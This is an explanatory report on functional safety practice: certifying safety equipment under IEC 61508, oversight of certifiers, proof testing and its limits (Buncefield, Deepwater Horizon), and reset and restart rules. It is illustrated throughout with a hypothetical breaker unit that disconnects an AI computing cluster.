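Before issuing the certificate, the assessors should check that the safety manual is complete. The manual for the disconnect unit would need to specify the breaker's position between the backup supply and the computers, how often to test it, the permitted temperatures, and the software version assessed. The certifier will probably never see the unit in a customer's data centre, so it is important that the installer follows the manual.

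The 61508 Association recommends that a certificate take up one or two pages and identify the product and its hardware and software versions, the safety functions, the standards applied, the highest achievable SIL, the limits of use and the safety manual. It warns that failure figures on a certificate may be a best case. It also says that a certifier should not issue a certificate if a relevant part of the standard was left out, for example if the manufacturer of a level sensor that depends on software asks the certifier to ignore Part 3, which covers software.

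Surveillance follows certification. exida periodically reviews engineering changes, field failures and changes in the development process, and it publishes a surveillance date so that buyers can see whether a manufacturer has dropped out of surveillance. If a certifier confirms a failure to conform, it must decide how to respond and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. The 61508 Association advises buyers to ask about surveillance when a certificate is several years old.

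### Legal approval

A certificate of this kind does not give anyone permission to sell or use a product. Each jurisdiction has its own arrangements for that, and the checks often differ.

In the European Union, manufacturers of many products assess conformity themselves, sign a declaration and apply the CE mark. For some riskier products, the law requires a *notified body* to take part in the assessment. A notified body is an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products under a particular EU law and has notified to the European Commission. It can act only under the laws and for the products in its designation, so a body designated only for lifts cannot approve pressure vessels. Some certifiers, including TÜV companies, are also notified bodies.

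exida says that a certifier does not need this status to issue IEC 61508 certificates, because the standard is not tied to a specific European directive. It also likens notified bodies to American testing laboratories and describes the criteria for both as a matter of measurement and calibration. That seems too narrow for machinery. The Machinery Directive, which a new regulation replaces in January 2027, puts logic units for safety functions on its list of products with stricter procedures, and a notified body that examines one has to consider whether the logic works. A manufacturer that follows harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements can still assess such a unit itself under the directive.

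The American laboratories are private organisations that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) recognises as *nationally recognised testing laboratories*. OSHA's rules generally require employers to use electrical equipment that such a laboratory has approved, and the laboratories test mainly for fire and electric shock hazards. IEC 61508 does not cover those hazards, because IEC's draft excludes dangers that arise from the safety equipment itself. A buyer who saw a laboratory's mark on the disconnect unit would know that the cabinet is unlikely to start a fire, but would learn very little about whether the breaker opens on command.

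Nuclear and aviation regulators approve whole installations and designs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a reactor and holds the operator responsible for every safety component in it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an aircraft design after the manufacturer shows that the design meets the airworthiness rules. Both regulators depend heavily on other people's work, but they arrange this differently.

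### How the US nuclear regulator came to accept SIL certificates

American reactor operators can buy safety equipment from a supplier with a special nuclear quality programme, or they can buy an ordinary commercial product and show that it is equivalent, a process called *dedication*. Dedication is difficult for digital equipment because testing alone cannot establish that software is dependable. Under a 1996 guideline from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), whose members include many electricity companies, a team of specialists typically visits the vendor, studies its development process and reviews the product's operating history. The NRC acknowledges that this takes a lot of engineering judgement and that the results can vary between reviewers. At the 2022 meeting, Warren Odess-Gillett, who spoke alongside Nack, said that in his experience the industry had avoided digital sensors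 because of the extra effort.

The industry began discussing SIL certification with NRC staff in early 2016. NEI then wrote NEI 17-06, a method that lets an accredited SIL certificate replace the operator's own visit to the vendor. Operators still have to test a product's physical properties and performance and, if the application requires it, show that the product can survive an earthquake.

Nack told the subcommittee that EPRI had gathered field data from well over a billion hours of operation of SIL-certified equipment, and that the failure rates on the certificates were conservative in all cases but one. In that case, comparing the field data with the certificate helped the manufacturer find and correct a systematic fault in its production. *Risk-Informed Design*, by EPRI's Matt Gibson (2022), reports more than two billion combined hours of operation for certified programmable controllers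 without a software common cause failure at platform level. The platform is the controller's basic hardware and software before anyone adds a program for a particular plant.

Two billion hours without a failure is a strong result, but it covers only the platform. If the hours are comparable and the records complete, it implies with 70% confidence that the platform's true failure rate is below about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Gibson separates the platform from the application program and the integration with other equipment, and treats those layers as less mature. The disconnect unit's faulty timer would be in the application program, which these data don't cover. Operating hours are also weaker evidence for a rarely used function, because a fault may appear only when the function is used.

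The data also lack figures for uncertified products. When subcommittee member Vesna Dimitrijevic asked about them, Nack said EPRI had not collected any because the study was meant to find out whether certified products were reliable. The study therefore can't show how much certification improved the products. They may be reliable because careful manufacturers are more likely to seek certificates. Another member, Vicki Bier, suggested that uncertified equipment may be just as reliable but comes with less assurance that it will stay reliable. That is a reasonable case for certification, but EPRI did not test it.

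NRC staff also had doubts about the supervision of certifiers. In comments on an earlier draft of NEI 17-06, they asked for more detail on periodic oversight and on how compliance with ISO/IEC 17065 is verified. The comparison of accreditation with nuclear audits found most of the accreditation requirements equal or better, but could not determine how an accreditation team would check the technical adequacy of a certifier's method. When NRC and industry representatives observed ANAB's accreditation of exida in 2021, they were concerned about how deeply ANAB had examined exida's method for IEC 61508. They examined the method directly using a supplementary checklist, which ANAB later adopted for its own audits.

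On 27 September 2022, NRC's advisory committee recommended that the agency endorse the method. It also told staff to make sure that applicants check whether a certified device fits the plant's architecture and its layers of defence, because certification alone does not establish this. NRC endorsed the method on 3 November in Regulatory Guide 1.250, *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Digital Instrumentation and Control Items* (2022). Operators may use the method but do not have to.

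The version of the guide that NRC staff sent to the committee that September attached several conditions:

- The certifier must hold accreditation from a body in the international recognition arrangement. The NRC did not review or endorse certificates from anyone else.
- Someone acting for the nuclear industry must observe the certification process every three years. Operators can share the work, but each remains responsible for relying on it.
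- The operator must confirm every certificate with the certifier that issued it, to catch expired and counterfeit ones.
- The endorsement covers the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. An operator with a product certified to a later edition has to check that the relevant requirements have not changed, which will become a practical matter once the third edition appears.

### Who pays the certifier

Manufacturers choose and pay their certifiers, which gives certifiers a reason to keep them happy. The subcommittee's chairman, Charles Brown, raised this problem repeatedly at the 2022 meeting and asked who was checking the people who check the checkers. Bier compared the danger to what happened at the big accounting firms, which were meant to hold companies to account but had become captive to them.

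The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known recent failure of a related arrangement. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a false reading from a single sensor. The FAA had certified the design but had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees, who acted on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. This system is called Organization Designation Authorization.

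During development, Boeing had extended MCAS to operate at low speeds and given it more power to move the tail. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also found that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft said that 39% of the delegated employees who responded to an internal Boeing survey in 2016 had perceived undue pressure.

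A certification company is in a better position than those employees because it has many clients and no single manufacturer controls its staff's careers. Nack added that manufacturers pay for the evaluation whether or not the product passes. The certifier therefore does not have to pass a product to get paid, but it still wants the next contract, and a manufacturer that expects one certifier to be strict can go to another.

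Nack's main reply was that certifiers depend on their reputation. If products with exida certificates failed often, buyers would stop accepting the certificates and turn to TÜV. David Rahn, another participant, argued that word gets out when a product fails far more often than predicted. This is plausible for a pressure transmitter that thousands of plants use and test every year, but much less so for the disconnect unit, which might sell in small numbers and receive a real stop command once every two years. Years could pass before anyone noticed that its certificate overstated its reliability.

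Accreditation adds an outside check on the certifier, but the certifier usually pays the accreditation body, which therefore has the same incentive as the certifier. The audits also cover only a sample of the certifier's work, so they are likely to catch poor records or unqualified staff but less likely to catch a wrong judgement in one product file.

Surveillance is limited because it depends on what the manufacturer reports. A certifier that visits every few years learns about design changes mainly from the manufacturer, which is contractually required to report them. MCAS became more dangerous through changes made partway through the programme, which the people who needed to reassess it did not fully understand. A strict certifier can reduce this risk by comparing the current software version with the one on the certificate.

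Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, though it takes effect after the harm. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. In the nuclear arrangement, the operator carries the legal risk. Brown suggested that an operator checking on the certifiers might have an interest in not finding a problem. Eric Benner, an NRC director, answered that the operator would receive the violation if anyone in the chain played "fast and loose". The owner of an AI cluster might also prefer not to find a problem with its disconnect unit, since replacing the unit could mean stopping the cluster.

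That leaves oversight by the regulator. The FAA had full legal authority over the 737 MAX but missed the problem because it did not sufficiently understand the function it was approving. Congress tightened the system in December 2020, in part by giving the FAA more control over which of a manufacturer's employees may act on the FAA's behalf. The 2021 observation of ANAB and exida went better. The observers knew what a technical review of a safety product should contain, noticed that ANAB's audit might not go deep enough, and had the audit changed before any reactor operator relied on a certificate issued under the new method.

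## Proof tests and physical inspection

A certificate describes the disconnect unit as its manufacturer designed and built it. Once the unit is in a data centre, contacts corrode, technicians change settings, and an electrician may reroute a cable. Morton describes a common misconception that a safety system, once installed, keeps working and stays certified by itself (*Matthew Morton discusses the importance of carrying out safety instrumented function proof testing*). The SIL depends on the owner's later checks, because the PFD formula assumes that somebody finds and repairs hidden faults at a known interval.

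### Five kinds of check

The equipment runs some of these checks automatically during operation, and these are called *diagnostic tests*. For example, the disconnect unit's controller might check its memory every minute and measure the current in the breaker's holding coil. Diagnostics find a fault within seconds or hours, much sooner than a visiting technician would, but only if the designers included a test for it. The controller can't detect that the breaker's contacts have welded together, because a healthy closed breaker gives the same readings.

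A *proof test* is a periodic test meant to reveal the faults that diagnostics miss. *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users* (Green and Bell, 2017) quotes the IEC 61511 definition, which adds that a repair can then return the system to an "as new" condition, or as close to it as is practical. Trying to open the breaker would reveal welded contacts immediately, but a pass only shows that the breaker worked on that day.

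In a *visual inspection*, someone looks at the equipment in place. The purpose, according to guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), is to find deterioration and unexpected modifications. An inspector might see water in the breaker's cabinet that will cause a failure next winter, even though the breaker passes today's test. Green and Bell's checklist also includes labels, damaged cables, the seals where cables enter the housing, and whether the wiring still matches its drawing.

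A *functional safety audit* examines whether people follow the procedures. An auditor who compares the test schedule with the records might discover that nobody did the last two tests, or that an untrained technician signed for them. A proof test would not reveal either problem, because the hardware could still be in perfect condition.

A *regulator's inspection* brings in an outsider with legal powers. Under HSE's offshore guidance on well testing, inspectors read the company's documents before the visit and then check on site whether the company meets set criteria. They see only a sample, but they can compare many sites and require changes the owner would prefer not to pay for. The trade magazine Offshore reported on one such audit in March 2026, in which the Norwegian regulator Havtil examined an onshore control room that supports a gas field and found five breaches of the rules, including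 inadequate monitoring of the alarm systems.

### A proof test from start to finish

Suppose two technicians test the disconnect unit while the cluster is running. They first need authorisation, usually a written permit naming the equipment, the people and the time allowed. They then close one *bypass*, a temporary parallel path, to keep the cluster powered while the breaker opens, and another to keep the data links up. The unit can't disconnect anything while the bypasses are in place. Lundteigen lists substitute protection during such periods among the basic requirements of functional safety, so the owner might post someone at a manual isolating switch with an open line to the control room.

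Technicians must test the unit before they clean or adjust anything. A breaker that has stood closed for a year may stick on the first attempt and open freely on the second. The first attempt is the most useful evidence because it shows whether the breaker would have opened in an emergency, and a technician who operates the mechanism before the test destroys that evidence.

The test should begin at the start of the chain, because a test button on the controller would not test the receiver. The technicians interrupt the supervisory signal at the receiver's input and start a timer. The controller should react ten seconds later, and the breaker and the relay should both be open within another two seconds. The technicians repeat the test with a stop command, and again with the controller's own power removed, to check that the unit fails safe. If the unit has two breakers, they have to test each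 one separately, because a working breaker would hide a stuck one.

At the other end, technicians measure the voltage across the breaker's open contacts, since an indicator lamp may show only that the controller has sent its signal. Green and Bell want the record to include the names, the date, the instruments used, the results as found and as left, and whether the function would have worked in an emergency. A breaker that opens in 1.9 seconds passes, but if it took 1.2 seconds a year ago, it probably needs attention. The instruments also need regular calibration. If a calibration shows that the timer was wrong, the owner has to recheck the equipment tested with it since its last good calibration.

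If the breaker fails, the technicians repair or replace it and run the test again. They then reconnect the supervisory line, close the breaker and the relay, and remove the bypasses. A forgotten bypass is particularly dangerous because the unit would pass all its self-checks and respond to every command without cutting the power. Someone who did not do the work should confirm that the bypasses are gone before anyone closes the permit.

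Green and Bell recommend that a senior, competent person try out each new proof test procedure on the real equipment, because a test that seems sensible when written may be impossible to carry out in the plant. If the procedure doesn't work, the engineers revise it and try again. Their paper draws on two decades of experience at British sites with major accident hazards.

### Setting and revising the interval

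*How to decide the proof test frequency?* (2019), by the functional safety company Risknowlogy, says the owner should first obey any law on test frequency, then follow the manufacturer's safety manual, and then do the PFD calculation. If these give different frequencies, the owner should use the highest. IEC 61511 mentions only the calculation. The article's author has been an expert witness in several court cases about IEC 61508 but has never seen a court decide between a manual and a calculation.

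For the disconnect unit with one breaker, the dangerous undetected failure rates add up to 0.013 per year. To keep the PFD below 0.01, the limit for SIL 2, the test interval T must satisfy 0.013 × T/2 < 0.01. The owner therefore has to test at least every 18 months or so, or yearly if the safety manual specifies it.

That calculation uses predicted failure rates, which the owner should later replace with observed ones. Lundteigen describes how engineers classify every recorded failure and regularly recalculate the rate of dangerous undetected failures and the PFD. If the PFD exceeds the target, they shorten the test interval. If it is comfortably below, they may lengthen the interval and save money. Green and Bell are more cautious, and say owners would generally change the data only if the observed failures are worse than predicted. Lundteigen also points out that more frequent testing doesn't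 make the equipment more reliable, so replacing a poor device may be better.

This feedback needs data from many devices. In Green and Bell's example, 750 identical devices run for ten years under the same conditions and have 14 dangerous failures, which is enough to calculate a rate directly. When there are fewer than ten failures, they recommend a statistical method that allows for the small number. The owner of a single disconnect unit would expect its breaker to fail dangerously about once a century, so the owner would learn almost nothing from their own records. Owners would have to pool their data, or the manufacturer would have to collect it from them.

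Owners of process plants also have to repeat the functional safety assessment periodically during operation. IEC 61511 does not set the interval, and an owner might choose five years. The assessors check whether the design assumptions still hold, for example whether staff do the yearly tests and whether stop commands are still as rare as the designers expected. They also look at modifications, such as new batteries connected downstream of the breaker. The proof test above would miss these batteries because the technicians keep the cluster powered throughout.

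### Faults that a test misses

*Proof test coverage* is the share of dangerous undetected faults that a test reveals. The basic PFD formula assumes 100%, but real tests often fall short. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance for the regulator's inspectors, gives several reasons. Testing would destroy some components, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder. Others can't undergo the usual test while the plant is running, or testing them would expose workers to toxic material or high pressure. Some kinds of failure can't be tested for directly, and sometimes the test method isn't good enough.

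Fully closing a shutdown valve stops production, so many plants do a *partial stroke test*, which moves the valve 10% to 20% of the way and back. This shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it would close fully or seal tightly.

*HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example** works out what such a test is worth. The plant shuts down only every four years, and the valve has these dangerous failure rates, which HSE made up for the illustration:

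| Failure | Rate per year | Does a partial stroke reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Solenoid fails to release the air | 0.005 | Yes |
| Valve sticks open | 0.004 | Yes |
| Valve doesn't close fully, or leaks | 0.001 | No |
| Other, unknown | 0.006 | No |

With only the full test every four years, the PFD is 0.016 × 4/2 = 0.032. If the plant adds a partial stroke test every three months, the first two kinds of failure, with a combined rate of 0.009, stay hidden for at most a quarter of a year and contribute 0.009 × 0.25/2, or about 0.001. Only the full test reveals the other two, so they still contribute 0.007 × 4/2 = 0.014. The total is about 0.015, less than half of 0.032.

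Even if the plant stroked the valve every hour, the PFD could not fall below 0.014. HSE concludes that testing part of a system more thoroughly stops helping beyond a certain point, because the untested part then accounts for most of the probability of failure. In this example, most of the 0.014 comes from "other, unknown" failures, so the result depends heavily on failures that nobody can describe.

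Engineers often estimate coverage by combining failure analysis with their own judgement, and different methods give different results. *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes* (Kriescher, 2025), a Swansea University doctoral thesis on emergency shutdown valves, compares a conventional failure analysis with a model that encodes expert opinion. The two estimates differed by up to 3% for a full stroke and up to 22% for a partial one. Based on the expert-opinion model, Kriescher suggests that plants could double the typical test intervals, from six months to a year for partial strokes and from one year to two for full ones. An owner would need good field data before relying on the longer intervals.

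### The disconnect unit with imperfect tests

The proof test described earlier keeps the cluster running, so it can't reveal every fault. For example, the breaker opens without its normal load and may behave differently when it has to interrupt the full current. Suppose each yearly test finds 90% of dangerous undetected faults, and the owner does a complete test, which actually shuts down the cluster, only every ten years.

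Green and Bell give the formula for this situation. With C as the coverage, T₁ as the interval between ordinary tests and T₂ as the interval between complete ones:

PFD ≈ CλT₁/2 + (1 − C)λT₂/2

For the unit with one breaker, λ is 0.013 per year. The 90% of faults that the yearly test finds contribute 0.9 × 0.013 × 1/2 = 0.00585. The 10% that it misses make the larger contribution, 0.1 × 0.013 × 10/2 = 0.0065. The total is about 0.012, which is only SIL 1, compared with 0.0065 when every yearly test is complete.

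| Testing | PFD with one breaker | PFD with two breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly, complete | 0.0065 | 0.0020 |
| Yearly with 90% coverage, complete every ten years | 0.012 | 0.0039 |
| Every three months, complete | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |

The table again leaves out the network relay. With two breakers and complete quarterly tests, the receiver contributes 0.00025, the logic 0.000125 and the breakers about 0.000127. Nearly all of the breakers' share comes from common causes. The total of 0.0005 is in the SIL 3 band, but the unit wouldn't qualify for SIL 3 because its single receiver doesn't have the fault tolerance that IEC requires.

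The one-breaker unit is as good as new just after a complete test, but its probability of failure then rises past the ten-year average, to about 0.025 just before the next test. An owner who wanted to stay in the SIL 2 band without a second breaker could do the complete test every six years, which brings the average just below 0.01. But if the true coverage were 70%, the ten-year plan would give an average of 0.024, and even six years would be too long.

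HSE's rule of thumb for test frequency is that the number of demands per year multiplied by the test interval in years should be much less than 1. Otherwise a fault is likely to show up in an emergency before a test reveals it. Using the earlier guess of one real stop every two years, the product for faults that only the ten-yearly test reveals is 0.5 × 10 = 5, which clearly breaks the rule. With complete quarterly tests, it is 0.125.

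Every real shutdown also serves as a fairly complete test if the unit records when each command arrives and when each contact opens. Lundteigen describes systems in process plants that collect such data automatically.

### Test results from the Norwegian shelf

Norway has unusually good figures on how often safety equipment fails its tests. Oil companies there report their results every year to the regulator, Havtil, which publishes them alongside the industry's own norms. Each percentage in the table is the share of tests that failed in 2025, averaged over all facilities.

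| Equipment | Failed tests | Norm | Facilities above the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detection | 0.2% | 1% | 3 of 73 |
| Gas detection | 0.5% | 1% | 10 of 73 |
| Emergency shutdown valves on risers | 1.6% | 1% | 9 of 70 |
| Blowdown valves | 1.4% | 1% | 20 of 65 |
| Deluge valves | 1.2% | 1% | 12 of 73 |
| Safety valves down the well | 1.9% | 2% | 26 of 85 |

Risers are the pipes that carry oil and gas between the seabed and the platform, so a riser valve that stays open can feed a fire with the contents of a pipeline. Blowdown valves release gas to lower the pressure, and deluge valves release firewater. The detectors fail much less often than these valves, which fits the usual pattern of the final element contributing most of the PFD.

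The riser valve's failed-test rate of 1.6% corresponds to a PFD of roughly 0.008, if the tests find every fault. The PFD is about half the failed-test rate because each test comes at the end of an interval, when a hidden fault is about twice as likely as on average. That PFD would use up most of the SIL 2 allowance before counting the sensor and the logic.

The number of facilities above the 1% norm in a given year is harder to interpret, because a single failure puts nearly any facility over it. A facility did 19 riser valve tests on average, so one failure would mean a failure rate of about 5%. The long-term averages are more informative, and 33 facilities have averaged above the norm for riser valves since 2007.

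The trend is mixed. *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas* (Vinnem, 2025), a review of 25 years of these data by an engineer who helped develop the project, reports that the share of results above the norm stayed level for the ten years to 2023. In its announcement of the 2025 results, Havtil says several barriers that used to miss the requirements are improving, perhaps because of greater awareness and better testing. Better testing should eventually reduce failures, because technicians repair the faults they find, but it could also increase recorded failures, because a more thorough test finds faults that an easier one would miss.

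Companies also fall behind on the maintenance itself. The total backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations nearly doubled in 2025, to its highest level since 2015. The backlog of safety-critical work fell somewhat, but several facilities still missed their own schedules for it. In the accompanying survey, more than 40% of workers said inadequate maintenance had made their workplace less safe.

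### The high-level switch at Buncefield

A proof test can also disable the equipment it checks. On 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at the Buncefield oil depot north of London. The vapour exploded, and the fire lasted five days, according to TWinFM, a news service for building managers.

The tank had two protections against overfilling. Staff watched a gauge, which had occasionally stuck since a service in August 2005. If the gauge failed, an independent high-level switch was supposed to shut off the flow automatically. That night the gauge stuck again, and the switch did not work.

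The switch had a lever that let technicians test it without filling the tank. After the test, they had to padlock the lever back in its working position. Elliott (2016), in *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident*, a presentation from the classification company DNV GL, treats the padlock as a safety constraint that the switch's manufacturer placed on the technicians. Without the padlock, the lever could drop to a position in which the switch no longer responded to a high level. The padlock was missing at Buncefield, so the technicians could raise the lever, see the alarm work, and record a pass, but leave the tank unprotected when they let go of the lever.

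The people involved did not know what the padlock was for. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) lists as one cause that the switch's installer, which also maintained it, did not understand its modes of operation. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, adds that the depot had fitted this new type of switch without assessing the change. Maintenance tests showed that the switch worked, but the operating staff said it did not. The maintenance contractors had scored well in a recent evaluation of whether they wore the right protective equipment.

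An inspector could easily see that a padlock was missing, but would think it important only if they knew its purpose. After the explosion, HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* told operators with similar switches to check them immediately. Inspectors would also need to know the purpose of the bypass on the disconnect unit, which should be conspicuous and should keep an alarm active in the control room while it is closed.

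### The cost of testing

Plant managers often object that a plant can test too much, because testing causes faults and downtime of its own. Buncefield supports this objection. Green and Bell partly agree, and say that fewer tests mean fewer chances to introduce errors. They estimate that one test of a single safety function takes five hours, stops production for eight, and costs about £137,550, including £136,000 in lost production and £500 in labour.

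The PFD calculation can include these errors. Suppose that one test in a thousand leaves the disconnect unit disabled, as happened at Buncefield, and that nobody notices until the next test. This adds 0.001 to the PFD however often the owner tests, since every interval starts with the same chance of a disabled unit. For the version with two breakers and complete quarterly tests, the PFD would triple from 0.0005 to 0.0015. An independent check after each test can reduce this contribution.

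Time in bypass depends on how often the unit is tested. If tests are a time T apart and each takes the unit out of service for a time h, the unit is in bypass for a fraction h/T of the year. Hidden faults add about λT/2, so the total unavailability is roughly λT/2 + h/T, which is smallest when T = √(2h/λ). The two-breaker unit has an effective λ of about 0.004 per year, counting only the common-cause share of the breakers' failures. If a test takes one hour, the best interval is about 87 days. Hidden faults and bypass time then contribute about 0.0005 each, so the quarterly schedule is close to the best possible. Monthly tests would make the unit less dependable unless someone stood by at the manual switch during each test.

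The objection is therefore a reason to limit how often tests are run, but a poor argument for long gaps between them. With yearly tests, the same one-hour bypass contributes only about 0.0001, while hidden faults contribute 0.002. The formula ignores mechanical wear, which could change this balance because a breaker's contacts wear a little each time it opens under load. Owners can save money by running complete tests when the plant is already down, and an AI cluster's owner could do the same during hardware upgrades.

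### The Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer

Maintenance was overdue on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig working on BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The well had a *blowout preventer*, a tall stack of valves and hydraulic rams, on the seabed. One of the rams, the blind shear ram, was supposed to cut through the drill pipe in an emergency and seal the well. On 20 April 2010 the preventer did not stop a blowout. The explosion and fire killed 11 people and injured 17, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014).

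The federal regulator required companies to follow the industry's recommended practice of taking a preventer apart, repairing it and recertifying it every three to five years. Neftegaz.ru's *Transocean accused over Gulf well maintenance* reports testimony from Mark Hay, the subsea supervisor for the rig's owner, Transocean, that the preventer had entered service in 2001. Its recertification was therefore due by 2006 at the latest, but Transocean had still not done it four years later.

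How well the rig as a whole was maintained is disputed. At the later trial in New Orleans, an expert for the spill's victims cited a maintenance report from the day before the blast that listed 222 overdue items, and accused Transocean of gross negligence. The Transocean executive who had led the company's own investigation answered that the rig was properly maintained, Bloomberg reported. The number of overdue items doesn't settle the dispute, because some may have been trivial.

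The preventer's overdue recertification also doesn't prove that recertifying it would have prevented the disaster. The Chemical Safety Board found miswired controls and drained batteries in the emergency system meant to close the ram if the rig lost contact with the preventer. A thorough test of that system could have revealed both faults. The preventer needed battery power to act, unlike the disconnect unit, which opens its breaker when power fails. But the board also found that the drill pipe had buckled inside the preventer, and that the ram punctured the pipe instead of sealing the well. No routine test with a straight pipe would have shown that problem, because it was a limit of the design. Summarising the board's finding for Bloomberg in 2014, Polson wrote that drillers and regulators misunderstood the limits of blowout preventers.

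American regulators responded to both problems. From October 2010, an independent third party had to verify that the shear rams could cut the drill pipe in use at the highest expected pressure. A 2016 rule required companies to take every preventer completely apart for inspection every five years, in stages if they preferred, while an organisation approved by the regulator watched and wrote a report. In 2019 the regulator kept the five-year inspection but let any qualified independent third party do this work without its approval. The company being inspected chooses and pays the third party, which brings back the incentive problem that certifiers have.

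Some of the records may also be false. *When All Hell Breaks Loose*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes alleged cases since 2010 in which inspectors cut corners and energy companies falsified safety tests. Engineers who recalculate failure rates from such records would overestimate the equipment's reliability and might lengthen the test interval. A regulator can reduce this risk by sending inspectors to watch some tests at short notice and comparing what they see with the company's records.

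## Reset, restart and reboot

After the disconnect unit cuts off the cluster, someone eventually has to reconnect it. The hazard that caused the shutdown may still be there, the unit itself may be faulty, and the cluster's users will want it back quickly. Several standards therefore regulate how a shutdown may end.

### Trips, resets and reboots

Computer engineers often say "reset" when they mean restarting a processor. In functional safety, a *reset* is the deliberate act that releases a tripped safety function and so permits a restart. For the disconnect unit, six events are easy to confuse:

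| Event | What happens | Effect on the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | The unit opens the breaker and the network relay | Loses power and network |
| Latched trip | The unit keeps both open, even if the supervisory signal returns | Stays off |
| Reset | An authorised person releases the latch | Stays off, but can now be started |
| Restart | Someone gives a separate command to close the breaker and the relay | Comes back |
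| Watchdog-triggered reboot | The unit's controller hangs, and a timer restarts it | Depends on the design |
| Scheduled power cycle | Staff switch the controller off and on at a planned time | Depends on the design |

A reboot of the controller must never act as a reset. If the controller records a trip only in working memory, it loses that record when it reboots. A controller that disconnects the cluster, then hangs and reboots, will therefore close the breaker once it receives healthy pulses from the control room, although nobody has decided to reconnect the cluster. A designer can prevent this with a relay that drops out on every trip and that only a key switch can re-energise.

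### What IEC 61508 requires

IEC 61508 leaves the reboot routine, and how often owners must restart their safety equipment, to each system's specification. The final draft of the first edition of Part 2 (IEC, 1999) requires the specification to cover start-up, re-setting and shut-down, along with any special procedures for restarting. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023) reproduces a similar list of operating modes from the software part of the 2010 edition.

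The requirements are more definite about what happens when a test reveals a dangerous fault. In the 1999 text, the permitted reactions depend on the subsystem's fault tolerance and on how often the function has to act:

- If the subsystem can tolerate a fault, the system may go to the safe state, or the owner may isolate the faulty part and keep running during the repair. If the repair takes longer than the PFD calculation assumed, the system must go to the safe state.
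- If the subsystem can't tolerate a fault and the function is a low-demand one, the owner may still keep running during a repair of the same length, but only with substitute protection that reduces the risk at least as much.
- If the subsystem can't tolerate a fault and the function acts frequently or continuously, the system must go to the safe state. Detection and reaction together must take less than the *process safety time*, the time between a failure in the equipment under control and the hazardous event.

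The 2010 edition also has a clause on fault reaction, and a template from The 61508 Association (2023) directs assessors to check each subsystem against that clause.

The second rule is demanding for the disconnect unit. With one breaker, the unit's PFD of 0.0065 corresponds to a risk reduction factor of about 150, while process engineers commonly credit a trained person responding to an alarm with a factor of about ten. A technician at the manual switch is therefore not an adequate substitute if the controller reports a memory fault, and the owner would normally have to disconnect the cluster until the repair is finished.

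### Rules for machines and process plants

A machine that starts unexpectedly can crush the person clearing a jam, so machine builders have detailed rules on restarting. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, requires the stop to remain in force until someone resets it by hand at the device that triggered it. On most machines, the button stays down until an operator twists or pulls it. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, only allow it to be restarted.

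IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, has the same rule. It also requires an emergency stop either to remove power at once (category 0) or to bring the machine to a controlled halt and then remove power (category 1). If a machine could move dangerously when power returns after a cut, the standard forbids it from restarting by itself.

ISO 13849-1, on the safety-related parts of control systems, treats manual reset as a distinct function. It requires a separate, hand-operated device and a deliberate action. The reset may work only if all the safety functions and guards are operating. It must not set anything in motion, so the operator then gives a separate start command. The reset button belongs outside the danger zone, where the operator can see that nobody is inside. Under the 2015 edition, the reset takes effect only when the operator releases the button, so a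 jammed or taped-down button can't keep resetting the machine.

Separating reset from restart forces people to decide separately whether the emergency is over and then whether the equipment and everyone near it are ready. On a large site, different people may be able to answer each question.

In process plants, IEC 61511 requires the safety system to hold the process in the safe state until someone initiates a reset, unless the safety requirements specification directs otherwise. Engineers can therefore use an automatic reset only if they specify it in advance. According to Lundteigen, the specification must state whether each function's reset is manual, semi-automatic or automatic.

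The reactor shows why plants usually latch their trips. Once the feed valve shuts, the reaction dies down and the pressure falls below 10 bar, but this shows only that the trip worked. The vessel still has no cooling. Without a latch, the valve would reopen and feed in fresh liquid, the pressure would rise, the valve would shut again, and the cycle would repeat until something failed.

### Watchdogs and start-up self-tests

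A *watchdog* is a timer that a program has to restart at regular intervals. If the program hangs, it stops restarting the timer, which runs out and forces the outputs to the safe state, reboots the processor, or both. The watchdog needs its own clock, because a timer that shares the processor's clock would stop if that clock stopped.

A simple watchdog can miss a program stuck in a loop that keeps restarting the timer. A *windowed* watchdog also reacts if the restart signal comes too early, which catches some of these loops. Another method checks that the program runs its steps in the right order. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 gives the most credit to combining timing and sequence checks.

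A controller should test itself at startup, before it energises any output. It can compare a checksum of its program with a stored value, write patterns to its working memory and read them back, and compare its clock with a second one. The draft of Part 2 listed in iTeh Standards' *prEN IEC 61508-2:2025* (2025) has separate tables for processors, fixed memory, variable memory, inputs and outputs, power supplies, program sequence and clocks, which a designer could use as a checklist.

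If a controller runs for five years without restarting, its start-up tests can't detect faults that develop during that time. Designers therefore repeat most of these tests as diagnostic tests during operation. They can test the output of the disconnect unit while the cluster is running by interrupting the holding current for about a millisecond, which is too short for the breaker to open. This reveals a transistor that has stuck on, but not welded contacts.

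A watchdog reboot clears a hang but does not fix its cause. The controller should count these reboots in permanent memory. If they recur, for example twice within a day, it should remain in the safe state until an engineer has investigated.

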